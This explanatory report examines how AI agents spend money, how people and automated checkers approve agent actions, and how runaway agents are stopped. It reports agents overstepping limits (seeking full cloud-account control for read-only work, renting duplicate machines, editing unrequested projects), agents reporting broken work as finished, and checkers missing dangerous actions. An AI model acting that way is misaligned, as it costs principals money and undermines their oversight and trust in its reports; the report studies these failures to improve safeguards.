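People tend to spend more on a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect or escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had people divide research money between two divisions of a company in two rounds. They were most likely to keep funding a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. A developer who picked the job and approved the first $9 is in a similar position, so a company might do better to have someone else decide on large top-ups.

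Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini, which did the opposite of Staw's participants. With $20 million to divide in the second round, the model gave the division it had first chosen an average of $14.4 million after good results and $4.7 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had made the first choice, it gave the failing division slightly more, $5.2 million.

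As an adviser, o4-mini never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division, but it also rejected most plans to move the money elsewhere after bad results. That makes its refusals less useful in a delegated checker. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99% of trials, compared with 46% when one was in charge and the other advised. A second agent that discusses the request with the first may therefore be a poor safeguard.

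In another condition, the researchers told the model to play an executive whose career, stock options and child's college fees depended on the failing division, and it put 69% of the money into that division. This result is probably better evidence about role-play than about coding agents.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in another model, gpt-oss-120B, under any of twelve conditions. In both studies, a model reads a description of an investment and makes a decision, so it may recognise the textbook problem. An agent in the middle of a job sees a long record of its own work instead of such a prompt.

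Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave search agents a history of ten steps down a dead end and checked whether the agents then switched to a productive line of search. Eight of nine models switched less often than they did after an equally long history of irrelevant searches. In seven of them the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, including 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the eighth, Qwen3-Next, switching fell from 87% to 23.5%.

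Xiao and Yu detected no difference in agents' behavior when they described the earlier work as the agent's own rather than someone else's. This suggests that agents carry on with whatever line of work is in front of them. The cause is probably not the attachment to one's own decisions that Staw found in his experiment. If so, handing a stuck job to a fresh agent with the full log won't help much, and it may be better to pass on only the original request and a short list of what has failed. The work histories in these tests were artificial, though. When Xiao and Yu steered agents into doing the dead-end work themselves, many runs ended before the agent had a fair chance to switch, and the agents that had a fair chance generally switched.

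A fishing game designed to study persistence in people gave a similar result. People stick with a goal long after they should abandon it, and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that GPT-5 did so even more. None of these experiments had people decide whether to grant an agent's request for more budget.

### Showing the agent what is left

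If agents misjudge their spending, an obvious remedy is to show them the remaining budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with web-search agents. After each tool call, the program showed the agent how many searches and page visits it had used and how many remained. With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of hard research questions from 12.6% to 14.6%. Two other models gained 1 to 2 percentage points.

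Whether the budget display saves money depends on the comparison. Liu and colleagues emphasise that Gemini with the display and a limit of 10 did as well as Gemini without it and a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. But when the limit was 10 in both cases, the display raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents a question and accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%. Without the display, agents often gave up early with most of their allowance unused. A principal who shows an agent its budget to save money may therefore find that the agent uses more of it.

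The display also came with advice on how to search at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of resources, so it is unclear how much the numbers themselves contributed. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this with a placebo in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. Their agents repaired short programs under a cap that allowed about two attempts. Some agents got a sentence stating the token budget, and others got an equally long sentence saying the task was part of a batch of evaluations.

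| Condition | Programs repaired |
| --- | --- |
| No cap in practice, no added sentence | 73.5% |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% |

Stating the budget showed no clear benefit over adding an irrelevant sentence (last row), although it seems to help if that comparison is left out. The 2.8-point difference between the two sentences could be chance, but the study was large enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 1 point. A countdown after every turn did no better than an irrelevant line in the same place. The cap itself cut the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179 and lowered the success rate by 20 points.

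These results don't refute Liu and colleagues. Nabi and colleagues used small open models, and an agent with two attempts has almost nothing to plan. A search agent with 100 calls can decide whether to open another page or try another approach, and it can count calls much more easily than tokens. Nobody has run the placebo test on a leading model with a long job, the case that matters most for the overnight repair.

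Some agents need help with pacing. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to build cheap tools that reproduced their own abilities, and some ran out of budget before submitting anything. A few improved substantially when the researchers let them continue, but the number of runs that fell clearly short of what the underlying model could do directly only dropped from 48 to 47 out of 60.

Anthropic now offers a countdown of remaining tokens as a trial feature for most of its current models. According to *Task budgets*, the model uses the countdown to set priorities and to finish with a summary instead of stopping in the middle of an action. The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it, and Anthropic recommends a separate hard limit on the output of each call. A developer can extend the budget partway through a job.

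The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each piece of text once, when the model writes or first reads it, while the provider charges for rereading the conversation on every call. In the earlier hundred-step example, the model processes about 11 million tokens, but the countdown would fall by only about 200,000 tokens plus the length of the initial prompt.

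## Do people examine the requests they approve?

A quote or a top-up request protects the principal only if somebody examines it before approving it. People mostly approve an agent's request to run a single command without much thought. They examine plans and plainly described purchases more carefully, but still approve many flawed plans and many purchases they never asked for.

### Commands and plans

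Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole job.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful reading, since most requests are routine and perhaps only three in a hundred deserve a refusal. Users' settings are better evidence of whether they examine requests. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed the prompts altogether or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. The people who still see prompts are probably more cautious than average.

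Many developers say they approve requests without examining them closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Among developers who carefully check the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. The actions that developers most often approved without close review were requests to reach the internet, outside services or connected tools. This is a concern for budgets, because an agent usually buys things through those channels.

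The 39% rejection rate for plans matters more for budgets, because a principal usually approves an estimate once, together with a plan, rather than before every command. The rate suggests that many users do read plans. If they treated plans the way they treat commands, attaching a price to a plan would hardly control spending.

The fact that users reject some plans doesn't show that they would notice overspending. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans, and many rejections may be requests for changes, which are easy to make before the work has begun. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Developers can check for all of these problems by comparing the agent's work with what they wanted, but they usually have nothing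 to compare a price with. And since agents mostly underestimate what they will spend, the quote for a job that will overspend will often look reasonable.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated checker.

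The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the checker blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed. Adding a human reviewer behind the checker would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, though the gain could be larger if people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts.

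People might examine the requests they approve, since the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. But even the fresh testers missed five dangerous commands in six, so tiredness can't be the main reason for the misses. Perhaps they couldn't recognise the danger in a line of code, or assumed that the agent's commands were safe.

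They may also not have cared much, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. A developer whose production database was at stake would probably look harder. Anthropic sells the product that contains the checker, and it published the result while announcing that the checker would become the default.

For budgets, the larger problem is that the experiment tested commands, not costs. A cost request might be easier to judge, because anyone can read "$40", while the harm in a shell command may lie in one unfamiliar symbol. It might also be harder, because deleting a database is nearly always wrong, while whether $40 is a fair price depends on the repair.

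### Small purchases nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test with money. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Two of those seven were purchases of $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain language and included the amount.

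One group approved or refused each action. For another, a model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money.

| | Asked about everything | Model screened first | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
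| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who had to decide on everything refused about two-thirds of the purchases, far better than Anthropic's testers did with commands. So people can examine spending requests when the requests are few and the price is visible. The other purchases went through, but some participants may have thought the insurance was a good idea, and none of them was spending real money.

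Showing people fewer requests didn't help here. When the model screened requests first, people spent about 12 seconds on each one instead of 8, but they blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who saw every request. The difference in blocking could be due to chance, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

The people who wrote their own rules did worst. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the assistant tried to buy something, and then most of them said yes. Yan can't tell why they approved more. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they already had spending under control. A principal who sets a budget policy of "ask me first" hasn't yet limited spending.

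### Can people tell a good plan from a bad one?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The agent wrote plans for six everyday tasks, including a currency exchange and the repayment of a $12,000 credit card debt. Three of the six plans were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans, and every participant said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

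People who couldn't edit the plans trusted both the sound and the flawed ones about 87% of the time on average, so as a group they showed no ability to tell the two apart.

Editing improved one of the flawed plans only slightly and made all three sound plans somewhat worse. Participants also reported more mental effort and frustration when editing. In the currency task, the agent had combined two transactions into one step, so it carried out only one of them. No one succeeded at that task with the original plan, and 10% to 13% did when they could edit it.

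This is an imperfect test of how developers approve plans for their own projects. The currency plan broke a formatting rule that participants had learned only minutes before, and the money was imaginary, whereas Claude Code's users know their code and have to live with the result. The study by He and colleagues still shows why a rejection rate is weak evidence of good judgment. Someone can reject many plans because they dislike the approach and still approve the ones with a hidden fault.

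Reviewers can work hard and still miss important faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents' work tested the code and looked at its output, but didn't make the particular check that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A principal could likewise spend ten minutes on a plan and a quote without seeing what similar jobs had cost.

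### Handing the decision to a checker

If people approve nearly everything, a company can have a model review the requests instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a model. Actions that only read, such as opening a file, run without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. The model reviews everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

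The checker first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the checker reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second review reduced this to 0.4%, or about two false blocks in a job with 500 harmless actions.

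The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the checker to a bad decision, and the results because they might contain planted instructions. So if the agent reads a price on a web page and places an order, the checker receives the order but may not receive the price. Anthropic's default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting strangers and bypassing review, so a cost checker would need different rules and information.

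When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program stops and asks the user what to do. If a script started the run and nobody is there to ask, the run ends. A developer who is asleep can't respond, and will find in the morning that the agent is still waiting or that the run has ended.

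The checker missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that overeager agents had actually attempted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the checker is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

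Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026, starting with those that its safety system had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker.

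This supports the tester experiment, but less strongly than it appears to, because users chose their own mode and those who approve by hand may work on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate of harm among flagged sessions will be lower there even if the checker prevents no harm.

Cursor has a similar reviewer. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption of the user. Most actions never reach it, because a list of permitted commands or a sandbox already covers them. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Unlike Anthropic's checker, Cursor's can open the files involved before it decides, which helps when a command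 only runs a script. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many dangerous actions it misses, so the low interruption rate doesn't show that it is safe.

### What approval costs the principal

Participants in Yan's study who reviewed everything took about 8 seconds per request. Anthropic says developers make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in response to its prompts. At 8 seconds each, 200 requests would take about 27 minutes, not counting the time it takes to get back to other work. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that approvals defeat the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

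The agent usually loses more time than the person. If the developer takes two minutes to notice each of those 200 requests, the agent sits idle for six hours and forty minutes. The 2 a.m. top-up request in the overnight repair needs perhaps a minute of the developer's attention but keeps the agent waiting for five hours. A principal can save attention by reducing the number of requests, and save time by making sure they arrive when somebody can answer.

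Neither Anthropic nor Cursor reports how long agents wait for answers. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't, but the most enthusiastic users may have adopted it first.

Supervising agents is also tiring in ways that measurements of time don't capture. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Developers who found handling approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they approve code they don't fully understand.

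### Few requests or many?

There is good reason to ask for approval rarely and to make each request informative. People who get too many prompts tend to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that safety was highest when the reviewer saw 64% to 72% of actions instead of all of them. This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires.

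Asking once at the beginning takes the least effort from users, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving whole plans as one way to reduce fatigue. It also points out that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while most approval prompts in current products show only a single line of raw command. This may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than commands.

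A single early approval may cover actions nobody foresaw. Suppose the developer approves the repair plan and a $9 budget. At one in the morning, the agent finds that the tests run out of memory, so it rents a larger server for $3 an hour. The rental serves the approved goal and at first fits within the budget, but the developer never considered it. If the agent doesn't shut the server down, the charges continue after the repair is finished.

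Agents have overreached in similar ways with permissions. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account before the checker stopped it. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace in order to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. In both cases, the user had approved a purpose and the agent chose means much broader than that purpose required.

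Checking in during the work catches some mistakes early. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that made planted mistakes, with either a few confirmations along the way or only one at the end. The intermediate confirmations cut the time to finish by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. When someone finds an error early, there is less work to search through and redo. The study measured time, but redoing fewer steps should save tokens too.

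A reasonable compromise is to approve the plan once, within narrow limits, and have the agent ask again only before going outside them. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly recommends that each standing permission cover a specific command, resource or range of values, and that the principal be able to revoke it. The developer could approve $9 for model calls on this repair until seven in the morning. Renting a server would then need a new request, even if it cost only $3.

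Developers who have had an agent use too much time or money seem to want it to check in with them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of those who had stepped in for this reason wanted the agent to check in when use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the other respondents.

### What a cost request should show

AWS warns that review becomes a formality when the reviewer sees only the proposed action. It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the possible consequences. To judge a request for money, a principal also needs something to compare the price with. For the overnight repair, a useful request might contain the following, with invented figures:

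| What the developer sees | Example | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | $9 spent of $9 approved; $2 more requested | Billing record |
| Progress | 34 of 40 tests pass, up from 33 an hour ago | A new test run |
| Likely cost to finish | Half of similar repairs needed over $3 more at this stage, and one in ten over $7 | Past jobs |
| Track record | 13 of this agent's last 20 jobs cost more than it quoted | Past jobs |
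| Obstacle | The remaining failures all involve one database | The agent |
| If refused | The finished repairs are kept; six tests stay broken | The program |
| If nobody answers | The agent waits until 7 a.m., then stops | The developer's settings |

With only the "Money" row, the developer would see a request for $2 on a job that is nearly done, and would probably approve it. The other rows make the request look much worse, because they show that the last hour of work repaired one test and that most similar jobs needed more than $2.

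Most of these figures should come from programs and records instead of from the agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken. An agent may also overstate its prospects when requesting permission to continue. Anthropic avoids this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from its checker. The developer should still see the agent's account of the obstacle, because it may be the only explanation available, but should be able to tell which statements are the agent's own.

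The request should also be short. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% of practitioners said they sometimes skip an agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of limited time, fatigue or too much information. The request can link to the full log. It should give prices in dollars, since few people know offhand what 800,000 tokens cost.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review. They suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check. A budget request could do the same by showing the new total beside the original quote. After three top-ups of $2, the developer would see "$15, originally $4 to $9" instead of just another request for $2.

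Finally, the system needs a plan for requests that nobody reads. AWS recommends a time limit, a second person to ask, and a safe default, which is usually to block the action. Pausing the overnight repair is safe because it only delays the work. But if the agent has rented a server at $3 an hour, waiting five hours costs $15, so the request should also include the cost of waiting.

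## Can a person stop a running agent in time?

A person can usually stop an agent in time if it spends a few dollars an hour, but not if it spends hundreds of dollars a minute. Pressing a stop button takes seconds, but noticing a problem can take hours or even months. Some charges also continue after the agent has stopped.

### What a delay costs

The money lost after an agent goes wrong is roughly:

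```
loss = spending rate × (time to notice + time to react + time to halt)
       + charges that continue after the halt
```

Suppose the overnight repair runs with no limit, and at 2 a.m. the agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $9 an hour. The developer wakes at seven, takes a few minutes to understand what has happened and stops the agent in seconds. The delay costs about $45, nearly all of it because nobody was awake to notice. If the agent has also rented a server at $3 an hour and the developer doesn't find it until noon, the server adds another $15 after the agent has stopped.

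Real spending rates vary widely. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a financial company used to reconcile its accounts. The agent found a corrupted empty value in the ledger, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour. It made more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each, so the bill grew by at least $833 a minute. The agent also disrupted live transactions, because it could write to the company's billing databases.

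Churchill reports the case second-hand, from Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an article on a security news site. The original source is *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) describes a slower case. DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. An operator asked an agent to index the network and gave it access to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five machines with 48 processors each, then applied its setup template repeatedly, renting duplicates of the whole set. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card, or about $4.50 a minute.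 AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community estimates suggest a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

A low spending rate doesn't help if nobody checks the bill. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project using Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months.

| | Accounting agent | DN42 agent | Amazon project |
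| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount spent | About $50,000 | $6,531 | $1.8 million |
| Duration | Under an hour | About a day | Nearly five months |
| Average rate per minute | At least $833 | $4.50 | Over $8 |
| Cost of ten more minutes | About $8,300 | $45 | Over $80 |

Amazon's project spent money about a hundredth as fast as the accounting agent but cost 36 times as much, because it ran more than 3,000 times as long.

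An average can also understate how fast an agent is spending by the end of a run. The DN42 agent kept adding machines, so its last hours probably cost far more than its first. If its spending rate climbed steadily from zero, it reached about $9 a minute by the end, and stopping the agent and its machines after twelve hours would have saved three-quarters of the bill, rather than the half it would have saved at a constant rate.

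A principal can work out the longest acceptable delay in stopping an agent by dividing the largest acceptable loss by the spending rate. For a loss of $1,000, that is 72 seconds with the accounting agent, about three hours and forty minutes with the DN42 agent, and more than four days with an overnight repair at $9 an hour. Somebody who checked every half hour would have limited the DN42 bill to about $140, but could have lost $25,000 to the accounting agent between two checks, so only an automatic limit can act in time at that rate.

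### Why people notice late

Billing data often arrives too late to help. InfoQ reports that AWS's cost figures can be up to 24 hours behind and that AWS's budget alerts use the same figures. The DN42 operator learned of the problem from the card charge.

AWS's activity log is much faster and records a machine's launch within minutes, so InfoQ recommends setting alerts for large machine launches as well as for spending. If such an alert had reached the DN42 operator in five minutes and they had shut everything down ten minutes later, the bill would have been about $68 at the average rate. It would probably have been even lower, because the agent would have had little time to rent duplicates.

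An alert helps only if the person who receives it recognises the problem. The DN42 operator had given an agent full access to a cloud account, and afterwards concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A message listing five machines by model number might not have worried them, but one giving the cost per day probably would have.

A useful alert for model calls is harder to set, because an agent makes them constantly even when nothing is wrong. The alert has to compare the number of calls with what is normal for that job. The accounting agent made more than 250 a minute, which would stand out if it usually made ten. But even if the alert arrived after one minute and somebody stopped the agent five minutes later, the company would have lost about $5,000.

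In another of InfoQ's cases, attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency and ran up $14,000 of Claude use on AWS in a single day. The agency normally spent $10 to $15 a month, so an alarm would have been easy to set if the spending figures had been current. At the attackers' average rate, the bill would have passed $50 in about five minutes.

Sometimes the principal has removed the signal that would have alerted them to the spending. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells a Fortune story about Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio. Jenkins had given an agent a prepaid token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. While out to dinner, he discovered that the agent had spent about $1,000 over a weekend.

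The refill removed any upper limit on the loss. Without it, the agent would have stopped when the wallet was empty, whether or not anybody noticed. At the same rate of spending, refills of $50 would have come about every two and a half hours, and a message with each one would have given Jenkins about twenty chances to notice. He considers the efficiency worth an occasional surprise of this size, and he may be right. If the agent's work is worth much more than $1,000 a weekend, watching it all weekend doesn't make sense.

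Churchill also points out that a spending figure doesn't show whether an agent is making progress or going in circles. At Churchill's company, Workloft, a panel of models samples each running job and judges whether it is getting closer to completion. Churchill gives no figures for how often the panel is right. There is some reason to doubt its accuracy, because the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely distinguish coding runs that would succeed from those that would fail. A repeated identical error, like the accounting agent's, should be easier to detect, and an ordinary program could count the repeats.

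Members of the DN42 network were watching the agent and discussing what it might scan on the day it first appeared. They refused to do its registration work and eventually banned it, but they couldn't shut down machines in somebody else's AWS account or control the bill. Lan Tian also describes efforts to waste the agent's outgoing AWS traffic, which may have made the bill larger.

### Do users watch the agents they stop approving?

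Users who stop approving each action could still watch the agent and step in when necessary. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code and of agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models.

Most stretches of work in Claude Code are short enough to watch. In the study, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall came partly because the number of users doubled, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

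Experienced users give the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. If that is right, letting an agent run until someone stops it works roughly as intended, because the people who do this are watching.

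The other possibility is approval fatigue, in which users get tired of the prompts and switch them off. Anthropic considers switching them off unsafe in most situations. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic doesn't report interruptions separately for sessions with and without manual approval. Suppose users who still approve by hand interrupt 15% of turns, and users who have switched approval off never interrupt. If 40% of sessions fall into the second group and all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is 9%, the same as Anthropic found.

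People who have used an agent hundreds of times probably do step in sometimes after turning off the prompts. But Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the increase. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. New users start with manual approval because it was the default, and they may not prefer it. And people who reach 750 sessions are likely to be enthusiasts, who may have been comfortable with agents from the beginning.

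People sometimes interrupt an agent because it is wasting time, but more often they do it to steer the work. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. The largest group, 32%, were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is the category closest to wasteful spending. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't report how long users took to notice a problem or how many runs they should have stopped but didn't.

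Claude Code also pauses to ask for clarification, and does so more often than users interrupt it. It pauses more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather test results (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). Higher-than-expected cost was not among them. These pauses can still save money by preventing an expensive wrong approach, but they won't reliably catch an agent that is confidently repeating a mistake.

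People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Complex tasks usually take more steps and therefore cost more, so people are less likely to be involved in the more expensive tasks.

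People can intervene less without getting worse results. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. However, these employees know the product unusually well, and both the models and the program were improving during that period.

All these figures date from when Claude Code asked for manual approval by default. Anthropic has since made its automated checker the default, so users no longer have to choose to let the agent run. The share of sessions without manual approval may now reflect the default setting more than users' experience or trust.

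Anthropic concludes from the study that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. That seems right for most coding work, where a turn lasts under a minute and costs little. But people can intervene only if they have enough time. A user who gives the accounting agent their full attention can still lose more than $800 for every minute they take to realise that the retries won't work.

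### One person watching several agents

Supervision gets harder when one person has several agents running. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) studied a similar problem at MIT in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. One operator supervised four highly autonomous simulated military drones, which had to destroy a set list of targets within a limited time. The researchers varied whether the plans changed at a low or high rate and compared four levels of help from the software.

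At the highest level, the software carried out actions such as arming a weapon unless the operator vetoed them (management by exception). Performance at this level was best on several measures, but the drones mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often than at the other levels.

One would expect this trade-off from a veto. The average result improves because nobody has to wait for permission when the software is right, but a busy operator may not react in time when it is wrong. Under management by consent, that operator would delay the action instead. The same trade-off applies to an agent that is about to delete a database or place a large order, where a delay usually does less harm than a wrong action.

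Operators performed worst at a lower level of automation, where the software predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to relieve the pressure. When they saw these predictions on a display, they tried to find the best schedule for all four drones at once instead of dealing with the immediate future, and became overwhelmed. A dashboard that projects the final cost of every running agent could have a similar effect. It might be better to show only the agent that most needs attention.

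Mitchell and colleagues also divided drones' waiting time into three parts: while the operator dealt with them, while they queued behind other drones, and while the operator hadn't realised they needed anything. The third part was the largest, and the researchers considered it difficult to eliminate. They concluded that there is a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

The drone operators were watching continuously, so people with other work would presumably notice problems even more slowly. But the simulation put operators under severe time pressure, and most coding agents allow more time. The experiment is more useful for understanding how supervision fails than for estimating how many agents a developer can handle.

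The queue matters most when several agents fail together. Suppose a bad record sends four copies of a company's accounting agent into a loop, and each takes two minutes to find and stop. After somebody notices, the first runs for two minutes, the second for four, the third for six and the last for eight. At $833 a minute, those 20 minutes cost about $16,700. A single switch that stops all four after two minutes would reduce that to about $6,700. Agents that share data, software or instructions are likely to fail together, so a company that runs many of them needs such a switch.

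### What a halt leaves behind

There are several ways to stop an agent, and each leaves something different running.

| What the person does | What it stops | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types "stop" in the chat | Nothing until the model reads the message and complies | The current step, and further steps if the model misunderstands |
| Presses an interrupt key or button | The loop of model calls | A command or outside service that the agent has already started |
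| Shuts down the computer running the agent | The agent and its local commands | Anything running in the cloud |
| Withdraws the agent's keys | New actions through those accounts | Machines it has already rented |
| Deletes what the agent rented | Further charges for those items | The effects of orders, messages and payments already made |

A typed message is the least dependable of these methods. The program has to add it to the prompt for the next model call, which may not happen until a long command finishes, and the model then has to interpret it correctly. "Stop deleting those" could mean that the agent should stop altogether or that it should delete something else. An interrupt button acts on the program, so it doesn't depend on the model's understanding. These methods all work best on an agent that isn't trying to avoid being stopped.

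The DN42 agent shows why the last two rows matter. Besides the machines, it had set up load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers, and small programs that run on demand. Stopping only the agent would have left all of these in the operator's account. At the average rate, machines left running would have added about $270 an hour.

The agent said that its AWS key would expire the following week, after which it could not have rented more machines. That would have been a poor safeguard, because the bill would have reached about $46,000 after a week at the same average rate, and an expired key doesn't switch off machines that are already running.

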